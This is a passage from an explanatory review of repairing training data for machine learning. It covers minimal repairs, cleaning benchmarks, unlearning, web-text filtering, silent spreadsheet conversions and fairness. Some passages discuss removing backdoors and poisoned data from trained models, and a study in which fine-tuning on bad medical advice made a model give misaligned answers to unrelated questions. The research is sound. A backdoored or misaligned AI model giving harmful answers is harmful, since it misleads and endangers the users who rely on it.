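Here w is the model's parameters, L is the training loss, and X^R is the set of all versions of the data with the gaps filled in. The classifier with its boundary at 1 is a certain model in the first case, but there is no certain model in the second.

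This kind of classifier is a support vector machine, and the examples that determine its boundary are its support vectors. Apart from some borderline cases, a certain model exists if no incomplete example can become a support vector. This condition is very strict if a missing value could be any number, because the classifier must then give zero weight to every column with a missing value. Otherwise, an extreme enough value would put the example on the wrong side of the boundary.

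Linear regression has a similarly strict condition. A model trained only on the complete columns must exactly fit every row that has a missing value, and the known values in the incomplete columns must not help reduce its remaining errors.

Zhen and colleagues made several versions of three datasets by removing values at random. They looked for a "certain" support vector machine, meaning one that is optimal however the missing values are filled in. They found one for some versions with up to 1% or 5% of examples incomplete, depending on the dataset, but for none with 10%. They averaged their results only over versions that had a certain model, so the results don't show how common such models are.

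The check is useful because deleting incomplete examples isn't always safe. On the Malware dataset, with 10% of examples incomplete, training on only the complete examples gave 84.0% accuracy, while filling the gaps with column averages gave 96.2%.

### The fewest examples to fill in

If no certain model exists, someone has to fill in at least some gaps. In *Learning Over Dirty Data with Minimal Repairs*, Zhen, Prayoga and colleagues (2026) define a minimal repair as the smallest set of incomplete examples that, once filled in, gives the dataset a certain model. This set depends on the model being trained, unlike the smallest repair under a set of rules.

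They assume that every missing value has a known minimum and maximum. For a support vector machine, the minimal set of examples to repair is then every incomplete example that becomes a support vector under at least one way of filling in the missing values.

Suppose there is a negative example at 0, a positive example A between 1 and 5, and a positive example B between 3 and 4. A is a support vector if it is at 1, and B is one if A is at 5, so both belong to the minimal repair. If someone looks up A first and finds that it is at 1, B's exact value no longer affects the model. The minimal repair still includes B, because the definition fixes the set before anyone looks up a value. Zhen and colleagues also describe a step-by-step version that checks again after each round of repairs and may need fewer repairs.

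A program can't try every position between 1 and 5, but Zhen and colleagues state a theorem that it only needs to try the minimum and maximum of each gap. An example becomes a support vector if a model trained without it doesn't score it far enough on the correct side. The score is a weighted sum of the example's values, so raising one value moves the score steadily in one direction, and the worst score is always at one end of the range.

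This reasoning covers only gaps in the example itself. Gaps in other examples change the weights, and then the worst case can be in the middle of a range, so the theorem doesn't hold in general. One counterexample is a hard-margin classifier whose boundary must pass through the origin, trained on a negative example at (0, 0, −1) and positive examples at (1, t, 0) and (−1, 0, 1.5). If t is missing and can be anything from −3 to 3, the example at (−1, 0, 1.5) is a support vector at t = 0 but not at either extreme. If that example also had a small gap in its second value, a program that tried only extremes would wrongly leave it out of the minimal repair.

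Even trying only extremes takes too long, since 30 gaps have more than a billion combinations of minimum and maximum values. Whether one example becomes a support vector can depend on how all the other gaps are filled. Zhen and colleagues show that deciding whether a single example belongs to the minimal repair is already NP-hard. Their approximate algorithm works as follows:

1. It sets every gap to its minimum or maximum at random.
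2. It picks an incomplete example and goes through all the gaps in the dataset. For each gap, it trains one model with the minimum and one with the maximum, and keeps whichever value brings the chosen example closer to being a support vector.
3. If the example ends up as a support vector, the algorithm selects it for repair.
4. It does the same for the other incomplete examples, then repeats the process on those it hasn't selected until it finds no more.

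The algorithm selects an example only after finding a way to fill in the missing values that makes it a support vector, so it never selects one outside the minimal repair. But it fills in the values one at a time, so it can miss a combination that would make another example a support vector. Running it repeatedly makes this less likely. Missing an example is worse than repairing one unnecessarily, because the model may then be wrong without any warning.

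### Allowing a small loss

A minimal repair can be large, so Zhen and colleagues also define an almost minimal repair. This is the smallest set of examples to fill in so that some model has a training loss within a threshold e of the best possible loss, however the remaining gaps are filled:

$$L(X^r, w) - \min_v L(X^r, v) \le e \quad \text{for every remaining } X^r$$

When e = 0, this is the minimal repair problem, so it is still NP-hard. The approximate algorithm gives each incomplete example a repair score between 0 and 1. It repeatedly searches for the missing values that would make the current model perform worst relative to the best possible model, adjusts the model, and raises the scores of the examples responsible. It then selects examples for repair, highest score first, until the loss is within the threshold.

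Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a neural network, so Zhen and colleagues instead require the gradient to be small however the missing values are filled in. A small gradient only means that training has nearly converged, not that the model is close to the best one.

They tested the methods on datasets from which they had removed values, so they could simulate an expert who supplies the true ones. With 60% of examples incomplete and values missing completely at random, support vector machines had these results:

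| Dataset | Accuracy with all gaps filled | Accuracy, minimal repair | Incomplete examples filled | Accuracy, almost minimal repair | Incomplete examples filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 95.9% | 96.4% | 16.7% | 95.2% | 3.0% |
| Tuandromd (Android malware) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 11.8% | 97.9% | 1.7% |
| Credit Default | 81.0% | 81.0% | 30.0% | 80.8% | 0.1% |

The Malware training set has 1,596 examples, so an expert would fill in about 160 of the 958 incomplete ones for the minimal repair, or about 29 for the almost minimal repair. The results aren't always this close to those from fully repaired data. With 40% of the same dataset incomplete, minimal repair averaged 92.4%, compared with 95.0% for full repair.

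These results don't include a model trained without any repair, so it is hard to tell how much the repairs helped. In Zhen and colleagues' 2024 tests, a model trained after deleting the incomplete 10% of Tuandromd examples was still 98.5% accurate. On Credit Default, filling in one in every thousand incomplete examples worked almost as well as filling in all of them. Malware is therefore the best test of the three datasets.

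The minimal repair for Credit Default contained exactly 30% of the incomplete examples at every level of missing data, which suggests that the program stopped at a preset limit. In another test on this dataset, the missing values depended on other columns and software filled in the selected gaps. Accuracy fell to 57% with 40% of examples incomplete and to 61% with 60% incomplete, compared with 81% for full repair. If the program did stop at a limit, it may have left out examples that mattered.

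Selecting examples to repair saves time only if filling in their missing values is slow. Zhen and colleagues tried several imputation programs on a bankruptcy dataset in which 54% of 8,402 examples had missing values. A program based on a diffusion model took 7,620 seconds to fill in every missing value. The total time, including selection, was 2,287 seconds for the minimal repair and about 20 seconds for the almost minimal repair, with little difference in accuracy. With a simple nearest-neighbour program, filling in every missing value took 5 seconds and the minimal repair took 29 seconds.

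They also report that almost minimal repair often made neural networks more accurate than full imputation did. But all 16 accuracies listed for neural networks with full imputation are identical to those for support vector machines, so the comparison may use the wrong figures.

### Cleaning in the order that helps training

Krishnan, Wang and colleagues (2016) warn in *ActiveClean* that retraining on partly cleaned data can make a model worse. The ActiveClean method lets a person clean data while the model trains, and it handles wrong values as well as missing ones.

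For example, suppose y equals x in four examples, with x at 1, 2, 3 and 4, but a faulty sensor has added 5 to every x. A line fitted to the faulty data still has the correct slope of 1. If someone corrects only the last two examples, the x values become 6, 7, 3 and 4, and the slope changes to −0.5.

ActiveClean avoids this by updating the model instead of retraining it on the mixture. It starts with a model trained on the dirty data, draws a batch of records (50 by default), and has a person clean them. It then estimates the gradient for the whole dataset as if it were clean:

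$$g = \frac{n_{\text{clean}}}{n}\, g_{\text{clean}} + \frac{n_{\text{dirty}}}{n}\, g_{\text{batch}}$$

The first term comes from records that people have already cleaned, and the second uses the new batch to represent all the records that are still dirty. ActiveClean moves the model's parameters a small step against this gradient, then draws another batch.

ActiveClean is more likely to select records with larger gradients for a batch, because cleaning them should change the model more. It gives these records less weight in the average to offset their higher chance of selection, and every dirty record keeps some chance of being selected. Ideally, it would choose records by their gradients after cleaning, but those can't be computed in advance. It uses the dirty values instead, and can adjust them by the average correction to earlier records with the same kind of error.

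Krishnan and colleagues tested this approach, called ActiveClean, on about 250,000 records of drug companies' research payments to doctors. They trained a support vector machine to detect disallowed payments. Nearly 40,000 records had inconsistencies, such as "Pfizer Inc." in one place and "Pfizer Incorporated" in another. The model detected 66% of disallowed payments when trained on the dirty data and 97% when trained on fully cleaned data. With ActiveClean, it detected 80% after people had cleaned fewer than 4,000 records, less than 1.6% of the total.

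For models with convex losses, whose only minimum is the best one, ActiveClean's expected error has an upper bound that falls as people clean more records, but people can't tell from this bound when they have cleaned enough. In Zhen and colleagues' test on Malware with 60% of examples incomplete, ActiveClean filled in 3.3% of the incomplete examples and reached 88.7% accuracy. The almost minimal repair filled in slightly fewer and reached 95.2%. On the other two datasets in the table, ActiveClean did about as well as the almost minimal repair.

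### Predictions that hold under every repair

A model can change without changing its predictions. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction certain if it is the same for every way of filling in the missing values.

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier has to label a new example at 5. The closest complete example is a positive one at 4, and a negative example is somewhere between 7 and 9. The prediction is certainly positive, because the negative example is farther away anywhere in that range. If the negative example could also be at 5.5, the prediction would be uncertain.

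If each of 1,000 incomplete examples has five possible versions, the dataset has 5^1000. When there are only two classes, a program can check a prediction without going through them all. To see whether "negative" is possible, it picks the version of each negative example closest to the new example and the version of each positive example farthest from it. If the prediction is still positive, no version of the dataset can make it negative.

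CPClean, the cleaning method in the same paper, also counts how many versions of the data lead to each prediction. From the share q of versions that predict each label, it calculates the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{\text{labels}} q \log q$$

Entropy is zero if all versions agree and highest if they are evenly split. CPClean picks the incomplete example whose repair should reduce average entropy on a validation set the most, and a person supplies its missing value. This continues until every validation prediction is certain. Any remaining repairs can't change accuracy on the validation set, but they could change it on other data.

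Karlaš and colleagues tested CPClean on four datasets. Standard imputation, which fills in missing numbers with the column's average and missing categories with its most common value, gave lower accuracy than the true values. The table shows how much of that difference each method recovered. Values were already missing from the baby product data, but the researchers removed them from the other three datasets, mostly from columns that mattered to the classifier.

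| Dataset | Accuracy, standard imputation | Accuracy, true values | Recovered by HoloClean | Recovered by CPClean after cleaning 20% | Recovered by CPClean at the end | Incomplete examples cleaned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products | 58.9% | 66.8% | 1% | 72% | 99% | 64% |
| Supreme | 87.7% | 96.8% | −4% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Bank | 55.8% | 64.3% | 11% | 52% | 102% | 93% |
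| Puma | 74.7% | 79.4% | −64% | 40% | 102% | 63% |

HoloClean ignores the classifier, and on two datasets it did worse than standard imputation. But CPClean had help from a simulated person who always picked the candidate closest to the true value. The amount of work saved also varies a lot. On the bank data, CPClean needed repairs to almost every incomplete example before all the validation predictions were certain. *A Survey on Data Cleaning Methods for Improved Machine Learning Model Performance* (2021) cites better results on five datasets, where CPClean on average recovered the whole difference after people had cleaned at most 36% of the dirty data.

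### The fewest label changes

Confident learning can miss consistent mistakes. DUTI, which Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, developed, uses a small set of examples whose labels experts have verified. It looks for the fewest changes to the training labels Y that would make a retrained model agree with the trusted examples:

$$\min_{Y'} \text{distance}(Y', Y) \quad \text{subject to } f_{Y'}(\tilde{X}) = \tilde{Y} \text{ and } f_{Y'}(X) = Y'$$

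Here f is the model trained on the new labels Y′, X contains the training features, and the symbols with tildes denote the trusted examples. The second condition requires the model's predictions to match its new training labels.

Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so DUTI allows mixed labels, such as 70% cat and 30% fox, and turns the two conditions into penalties. It starts with a high penalty on label changes and repeatedly halves it, flagging more labels until it has flagged as many as an expert is willing to check. It also suggests a replacement for each flagged label.

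In one test, Zhang and colleagues generated 100 points along a sine wave and flipped one peak upside down, which made 24 values wrong. They gave DUTI three trusted points near one side of that peak. DUTI flagged errors across the whole peak, while influence functions and a nearest-neighbour method found only those near the trusted points and missed about half.

"Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items" also tests DUTI on 340 loan applications from a dataset that may be biased against applicants under 25, with 40 trusted examples. DUTI found wrong labels more accurately than the methods it was compared with. However, a label counted as wrong if it disagreed with a classifier trained on older applicants, so these weren't verified mistakes.

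A third test used 400 images of digits with labels that a neural network had assigned to blurred copies of them, and 133 of these labels were wrong. With 160 trusted images, DUTI suggested the correct label for more than half of these errors within the first 200 images it flagged.

A model can also get trusted examples wrong even when all its training labels are right. It may be too simple for the problem, it may have overfitted, or it may have little training data near the trusted examples. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case of each, and every label that DUTI flagged as a possible error was correct.

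All four approaches depend on assumptions about where the errors are:

| Method | Assumptions about the errors | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal or almost minimal repair | Gaps are the only errors, they occur only in features, and each missing value has a known range | True values for the selected examples |
| ActiveClean | Each error affects a single record, and a person can correct it | Cleaned batches of records |
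| CPClean | Labels are correct, and the true value of each uncertain example is among the candidates | The right candidate for selected examples, and a complete validation set, which needs no labels |
| DUTI | Errors are in the labels, and the model suits the problem | Trusted examples and checks of flagged labels |

Of these methods, only ActiveClean could catch a plausible but wrong salary that no detector has flagged, and only if it sampled that record and the person checking it recognised the error.

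### Correcting a model after training

Sometimes people discover bad data only after training a model on it. Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the effect of particular examples. Much of this research concerns privacy requests, where developers know which examples to remove. The ideal result is then the model they would get by retraining without those examples, which faster methods are designed to approximate.

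*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) deals with the harder case in which people have found only some of the bad examples. The share they have found is

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{bad examples found}}{\text{all bad examples}}$$

Retraining is no longer ideal when people miss some of the bad examples, because those stay in the data. If 1% of 100,000 training examples are bad and people find 80% of them, the retrained model still learns from 200 bad examples. In the paper's experiments, which also manipulated 1% of the data, finding 80% of the bad examples wasn't enough for retraining to remove the harm.

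Selective synaptic dampening can do better than retraining. It weakens the parameters that matter much more to the identified bad examples than to the rest of the data. It removed one kind of backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, probably because they all contained the same trigger pattern, but this also significantly reduced the model's overall accuracy. The method failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes.

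More recent work hasn't solved this problem. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods quickly get worse when γ is below 0.8, and that they fail against adversarial corruption or large-scale poisoning. Developers usually can't tell whether they have reached 0.8, since they don't know how many bad examples there are in total.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) presents a method that doesn't require the original training data. Researchers take a small substitute dataset with wrong labels, train the model further on it, and record how the parameters change. They then subtract a multiple α of this change τ from the original parameters θ:

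$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\tau$$

This assumes that learning the substitute errors changes the model in much the same way as learning the real ones did. The researchers also tried the method on models trained on the original MNIST digits and CIFAR-100 photographs, with no errors added. As they increased α, they recorded the first 64 training images in each dataset whose predictions moved away from their given labels. Many were probably mislabelled or ambiguous, but others were only unusual, so the subtraction can also make a model misclassify rare examples that are correctly labelled.

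## Does repairing training data improve the trained model?

Repairing training data sometimes improves the trained model, but it often makes no measurable difference, and automatic repair can make the model worse. In Ni and colleagues' tests, at least one of ten algorithms usually helped, but this doesn't show how often a single algorithm would help. Two other benchmarks give a better idea of that.

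### The odds of an improvement

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested automatic cleaning on 14 real datasets with seven kinds of classifier. They covered missing values, outliers, duplicates, wrong labels, and inconsistent spellings such as "CA" and "California". They repeated each experiment on 20 random train/test splits, then used significance tests to decide whether cleaning had improved or worsened the results.

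Some experiments compared a model trained on dirty data with one trained on cleaned data, using the same cleaned test set for both. Others trained a model on cleaned data and compared its results on dirty and cleaned test sets. For missing values, every experiment compared filling the gaps with deleting the rows that contained them.

| Error type | Experiments | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
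|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent spellings | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Cleaning improved the trained model in 35% of the 1,204 experiments, made no clear difference in 51% and made the model worse in 14%. These figures measure average performance, so they can miss losses for particular groups of people.

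The benefit of filling in missing values depended heavily on the dataset. It worked better than deletion in 86% of the experiments on a census dataset, but made no clear difference in 88% of those on Airbnb listings. More sophisticated repair didn't reliably help. HoloClean beat deletion in 38% of its experiments with missing values, while filling them in with the column's median or most common value did so in 64%.

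Choosing the model and cleaning method on validation data eliminated every case in which cleaning outliers did harm, but cleaning duplicates still did harm in three of eight cases. Manual cleaning did better than automatic cleaning on the two datasets where people had filled in missing values or corrected labels by hand.

Abdelaal, Hammacher and Schöning (2023), in *REIN*, tested 19 detection methods and 19 repair methods on 14 datasets. Two of these had real errors, and the researchers added errors to the other 12. Since they knew the true values, they could also train models on fully correct data.

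Errors in the features usually did little harm to classifiers, but regression and clustering worked much better with correct data. In one regression test, a model's typical error was 1.54 with correct data and between 1.78 and 35.9 with the dirty and repaired versions. Ni and colleagues' tables probably contained too few numbers to show this effect.

*REIN* also shows that models trained on data with a poor repair score don't always perform badly. The detector KATARA flagged many correct cells, and some tables repaired from its flags were less accurate than the dirty tables. Yet models trained on those repaired tables often did about as well as models trained on other repaired versions.

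### Why the results differ

Errors in training data harm some models more than others. A nearest-neighbour classifier relies on distances between examples, which a single extreme value can distort. In *CleanML*, replacing outliers improved this classifier in 52% of experiments, compared with 12% for AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers.

Deletion also shrinks the sample, and it can remove good examples, such as when a program mistakes two different customers for duplicates and deletes one. Li and colleagues say such mistakes are why removing duplicates so often did harm. The more aggressive of their two duplicate detectors made results worse in 34% of experiments, and the more cautious one in 11%.

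The same trade-off appears in text. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) reports tests on two collections of labelled Russian text. In the smaller, with 8,524 examples, two detectors flagged 14% to 18% of the examples as possible errors. Removing them gave better results than removing examples at random, but no better than keeping everything. The flagged examples were apparently less useful than average, but not harmful enough to be worth deleting. In the larger collection, with 49,123 examples, the detectors flagged less than 10%, and removing those didn't help either.

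But deletion can be the right repair. One of the *REIN* datasets, a list of citations, contained duplicates and wrong labels. Deleting the flagged rows made most classifiers about as good as they were with correct data. Several programs instead filled in new values, which doesn't remove duplicates, and made the classifiers much worse.

Errors can also occur at prediction time. Abdelaal and colleagues trained two regression models on dirty or repaired data and tested them on correct data, then did the reverse. The models did much better when the errors were in the training data than when they were in the test data. This makes sense because one bad training row is diluted by thousands of others, but a bad value at prediction time directly affects the prediction. Cleaning only the training data may therefore leave the larger problem unsolved. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning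 pipelines* warns that cleaning training and test data differently can itself create a mismatch between them.

Finally, cleaning the test set changes what the test measures. In the *CleanML* table, cleaning wrong labels seems to help in 47% of experiments, but this figure combines two very different results:

| Labels cleaned | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 19% | 59% | 22% |
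| In the test data | 75% | 18% | 8% |

Cleaning the training labels did harm slightly more often than it helped. Most of the apparent benefit came from cleaning the test labels. Some of that benefit is legitimate, since a prediction shouldn't count as an error just because it differs from a wrong label. But the cleaning program uses confident learning, which flags labels that a model rates as improbable. Changing or removing those labels in the test set can raise measured accuracy even if they were right.

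Most of these label errors were also artificial. On Clothing, the one dataset with real errors, automatic cleaning made results worse in 9 of 14 experiments.

### Repairing function calls

Language models can now run this kind of experiment themselves. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a damaged training set and measured how well a smaller model performed after training on each one's improved version.

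The data consisted of about 40,000 examples of function calling, in which a model responds to a request by calling a program. For instance, a request for a three-day forecast for Paris should produce a call to a weather function with the values "Paris" and 3. Some examples contained requests that needed no call. The researchers damaged 42% of all the examples, using seven kinds of corruption:

- turning a number into text
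- deleting a value that the function needs
- adding a value that the function doesn't accept
- calling a similar but wrong function
- replacing a value with another plausible one
- making the function's description contradict the call
- pairing the call with a different request

The language models had no information about which examples were damaged or how. They could delete examples, repair them, remove duplicates, write new ones or change the mix of request types. They couldn't go through the data one example at a time, so they had to process it in bulk by writing code or using a small language model. They could submit at most 16,000 examples per round. A fixed program then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the submitted data and returned that model's score. Each language model had 24 hours and up to 20 rounds.

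| Training data | Main test | Separate benchmark (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 random examples from the damaged data | 70.45 | 55.18 |
| Datasets from the seven language models (range of averages) | 80.82–81.98 | 57.26–59.44 |
| 16,000 examples chosen from the data before damage | 81.65 | 60.23 |

The functions that the main test requires never appear in the training data, but they come from the same collection. BFCL draws on other sources, and the language models never received their scores on it. They recovered 93% to 103% of the difference in score between training on damaged and clean data on the main test, but only 41% to 84% on BFCL. The main test scores may be slightly too high, because each is the best of about ten rounds on the same test.

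Feedback seems to have mattered a lot. The language models' first datasets scored an average of 73.2, and 5 of the 21 did worse than the random sample, although some may have been deliberate trial runs. GPT-5.6-Sol was an exception, averaging 79.8 on its first attempts. Repairing a dataset once, without training and testing a model on it, would probably give worse results than the final ones.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from repair. About 23,000 examples were undamaged, so a language model with perfect detection could have filled its quota of 16,000 without correcting anything. At least one model, GLM-5.2, did make corrections, turning text back into numbers where appropriate and leaving non-numeric identifiers alone.

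### Filtering or rewriting web text

Developers of language models usually discard most of the web text they collect, because much of it is repetitive or incoherent.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this filtering is necessary. They applied five filters to a sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. They then trained models of various sizes on each version, going through the text many times.

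Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of this for four of the five filters. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order, probably because they could still learn which words occur together.

Filtering can still help. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on everything would beat one common filter only when training uses around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They also point out that false text written to look like good text could still do harm, but report finding little of it in Common Crawl.

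Rewriting is a way to use discarded pages without so much computation. *Recycling the Web* compares models trained on filtered text with models that also received pages rewritten by a language model. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect:

| Model size (parameters) | Filtered text | Rewritten text only | Filtered and rewritten text | Filtered text from twice as many pages |
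|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| 3 billion | 0.362 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.369 |
| 7 billion | 0.420 | – | 0.445 | 0.425 |

Doubling the supply of web pages helped less than adding rewritten text, about 82% of which came from pages that the filter would have discarded. However, the 3-billion-parameter model's score depended on the ratio of rewritten text to web pages, and equal amounts gave only 0.364. The rewriting model had 70 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from what it learned in training rather than from the discarded pages.

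Rewritten text alone did worse than filtered text, but *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rephrase web pages, reports that its rephrased text did better than the filtered originals and that combining the two was better still. Some developers already rewrite discarded text. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that rejects over 80% of Korean web text. The developers rewrite some of the rejected pages and put them through the filter again, so a bad rewrite can still be rejected.

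### Deleting or correcting wrong examples

Wrong answers do much more harm in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of examples. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when just 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. Deleting or correcting the errors is therefore better than leaving them in.

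*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for search models, which learn from examples that each contain a query, one or more relevant passages, and a set of similar passages labelled irrelevant. Many of the "irrelevant" passages do answer the query. GPT-4o-mini flagged such mistakes and GPT-4o checked them. Together they found at least one wrong label in about 356,000 of 680,000 examples.

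The researchers then trained a small search model on four versions of the data. The scores measure the quality of the first ten search results, with 1 as the maximum:

| Treatment | 16 test datasets | The 7 of these unlike the training data | 5 specialist subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| Delete the whole example | 0.506 | 0.423 | 0.364 |
| Delete only the mislabelled passages | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.374 |
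| Relabel those passages as relevant | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.386 |

Deleting whole examples discarded over half the training data and made the model slightly worse. Relabelling gave the best results in all three columns, and also for a larger model with 7 billion parameters. But this kind of repair is easy because there are only two possible labels, so knowing that one is wrong is enough to correct it.

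Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, studied a harder case, where correcting an example means writing a new answer. Fine-tuning a language model on bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations. In other runs, Epifano deleted some of the bad answers or had another language model replace them with correct ones.

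With no changes to the data, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to 56 unrelated questions were misaligned. The other results were:

| Share of bad answers treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

These are averages of three runs, and the difference in the first row could be due to chance. Correction also beat deletion with a different base model and with bad financial advice.

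Part of the explanation could be that every run had the same number of training steps, so after deletion the model went through the remaining examples, including the bad ones, more than once. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Epifano deleted half of the bad answers, the model saw bad answers about 4,600 times. The model was less misaligned when Epifano corrected a quarter of them instead, even though it saw bad answers about 5,100 times. The correct answers themselves must have helped. Rewording bad answers while keeping the bad advice had no clear benefit.

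The case for deletion is stronger when the detector finds nearly all the bad examples and plenty of good ones remain. Epifano never deleted more than half of the bad answers, so the results don't cover that situation. Correction can also introduce new falsehoods, which deletion can't, although a judge model still rated only 14 of the 1,712 replacements in the 25% test as bad advice. A language model can write sound medical advice because it has learned a lot about medicine, but it couldn't work out an invented film's code from what it has learned.

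Correcting bad examples does not always work better than deleting them. In a study that Epifano cites, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used examples that mark one of two answers as better. Switching which answer was marked as better reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting the examples did, but only at the largest of the three amounts they tried.

When nobody knows the right answer to a bad example, replacing it with a good example of something else may still help. Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The misalignment rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction. In a model that had already learned the bad advice, a short period of further training on corrections of the original answers reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical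 questions reduced it almost as much, to 2.5%. The same amount of training on ordinary conversations reduced it only to 14.9%.

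## What harm do silent corrections do, and how can they be made visible?

A silent correction is an automatic change to data, made without a record or warning for the people who use it. If the change is wrong, nobody knows to look for it, and the original value may be gone. Even if each change seems reasonable, many of them together can distort a dataset, for instance by removing most of the records about one group of people.

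### Genes that became dates

Microsoft Excel and Google Sheets convert text that looks like a date into a date, including several human gene names. SEPT1 becomes 1 September, for example, and MARCH1 becomes 1 March. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gene name errors* that the programs do this without notifying users, who could not switch the conversion off.

*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* covered 18 journals and found gene names converted by Excel in 704 (19.6%) of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files. That result got a lot of attention in 2016, so Abeysooriya and colleagues expected the problem to shrink. They searched genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and opened every suspect file to confirm the errors. Of 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, 3,436 (30.9%) had converted names, and the yearly share stayed between 28% and 33%.

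Their figure is higher partly because they covered more journals and partly because they also looked for five-digit numbers. Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so 1 March 2016 is 42430. If someone changes the cell's format to text or a number, only the count remains, and it looks nothing like a gene name.

Some of these conversions can't be undone. The genes MARC1 and MARCH1 both become Mar-01, so the date alone doesn't show which gene the cell named. *Gene Updater* describes a web tool that restores gene names. Of 81 files published in June 2022 that contained gene names, 28 had date errors. The tool could repair 78.6% of the 28, but the rest contained Mar-01 or Mar-02 and had no other column that identified the gene.

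These errors spread to databases that reuse the lists, where a model may learn from them, even if they rarely affect a paper's conclusions, as some researchers argue. The committee that names human genes has since changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1. But Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names across 104 kinds of organism that Excel still converted. Versions of Excel in other languages may convert more. For example, AGO2 can become 2 August, probably in Spanish or Italian.

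### Groups that disappear

Deleting rows can remove far more of one group than of another. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs*, using US census survey data in which 20% of the people have a disability. They added errors, making the disabled group's records four times as noisy as the others, and then repaired the data under nine functional dependencies, such as citizenship → nativity (whether someone was born in the country).

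The subset repair that deleted the fewest rows kept 64.25% of the data, but the disabled group's share fell from 20% to 9%. A fast approximation algorithm removed the group entirely. Neither algorithm used disability to decide what to delete. Noisier records have more conflicts, so minimizing deletions tends to remove them.

It is possible to require that the repair preserve the group's share. The best repair that did so kept only 34.25% of the rows. For every 100 original rows, these percentages imply roughly the following:

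| Data | Rows, disabled people | Rows, other people | Disabled people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Smallest subset repair | 5.8 | 58.5 | 9% |
| Smallest subset repair that preserves the share | 6.9 | 27.4 | 20% |

Preserving disabled people's share of the data saves only about one more of their records per 100 rows. Most of the change comes from deleting another 31 records of other people. The resulting training data would have the right proportions but hardly any more examples of disabled people.

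The number of extra deletions needed to preserve the split between groups depends on how the errors are distributed. Another test used 10,000 rows with an 80–20 split between people born in the US and abroad. When both groups were equally noisy, the smallest repair deleted 28.8% of the rows, and preserving the split raised this only to 29.6%. When the smaller group was four times as noisy, preserving the split raised deletions from 25.9% to 52.8%.

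Liu and colleagues also used the Flights data, which has real conflicts. It contains no groups of people, so they treated two source websites as the groups. In a sample of 8,000 rows, the smallest repair changed the split between the websites from 54–46 to 65–35. Preserving the original split raised deletions only from 48.4% to 50.0%. Many possible repairs are often nearly the same size, so a program that ignores groups may pick a lopsided one by chance.

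Requiring a repair to preserve group shares also makes it harder to compute. With a single rule such as facility → city, finding the fewest rows to delete is normally easy, but this requirement makes the problem NP-hard if the number of groups can grow with the table. An exact program took 18 hours on one table of 10,000 rows. A faster method repaired a million rows in about six hours. On tables small enough to compare the two, it kept at least 94% as many rows as the exact program.

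Changing values instead of deleting rows doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On the same census data, a repair program called Nadeef satisfied all the rules and left the disabled group's share unchanged. But it changed one person's record from Asian and foreign-born to white and native-born while leaving the birthplace as the Philippines. Another program, HoloClean, made no changes, so every rule violation remained.

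### Repairs that help some people more than others

A repair can also make a model treat groups less equally. In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained and tested 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They filled in missing values, replaced outliers with typical values, and flipped labels that confident learning flagged as wrong. They compared the resulting models with ones trained on the uncleaned data.

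They measured three gaps between a privileged group and a disadvantaged one. In lending, the recall gap is the difference between the groups in the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. If a bank approves 80% of creditworthy men and 70% of creditworthy women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The precision gap is the difference in the share of approved applicants who turn out to be creditworthy, and the approval gap is the difference in the share of all applicants who get a loan.

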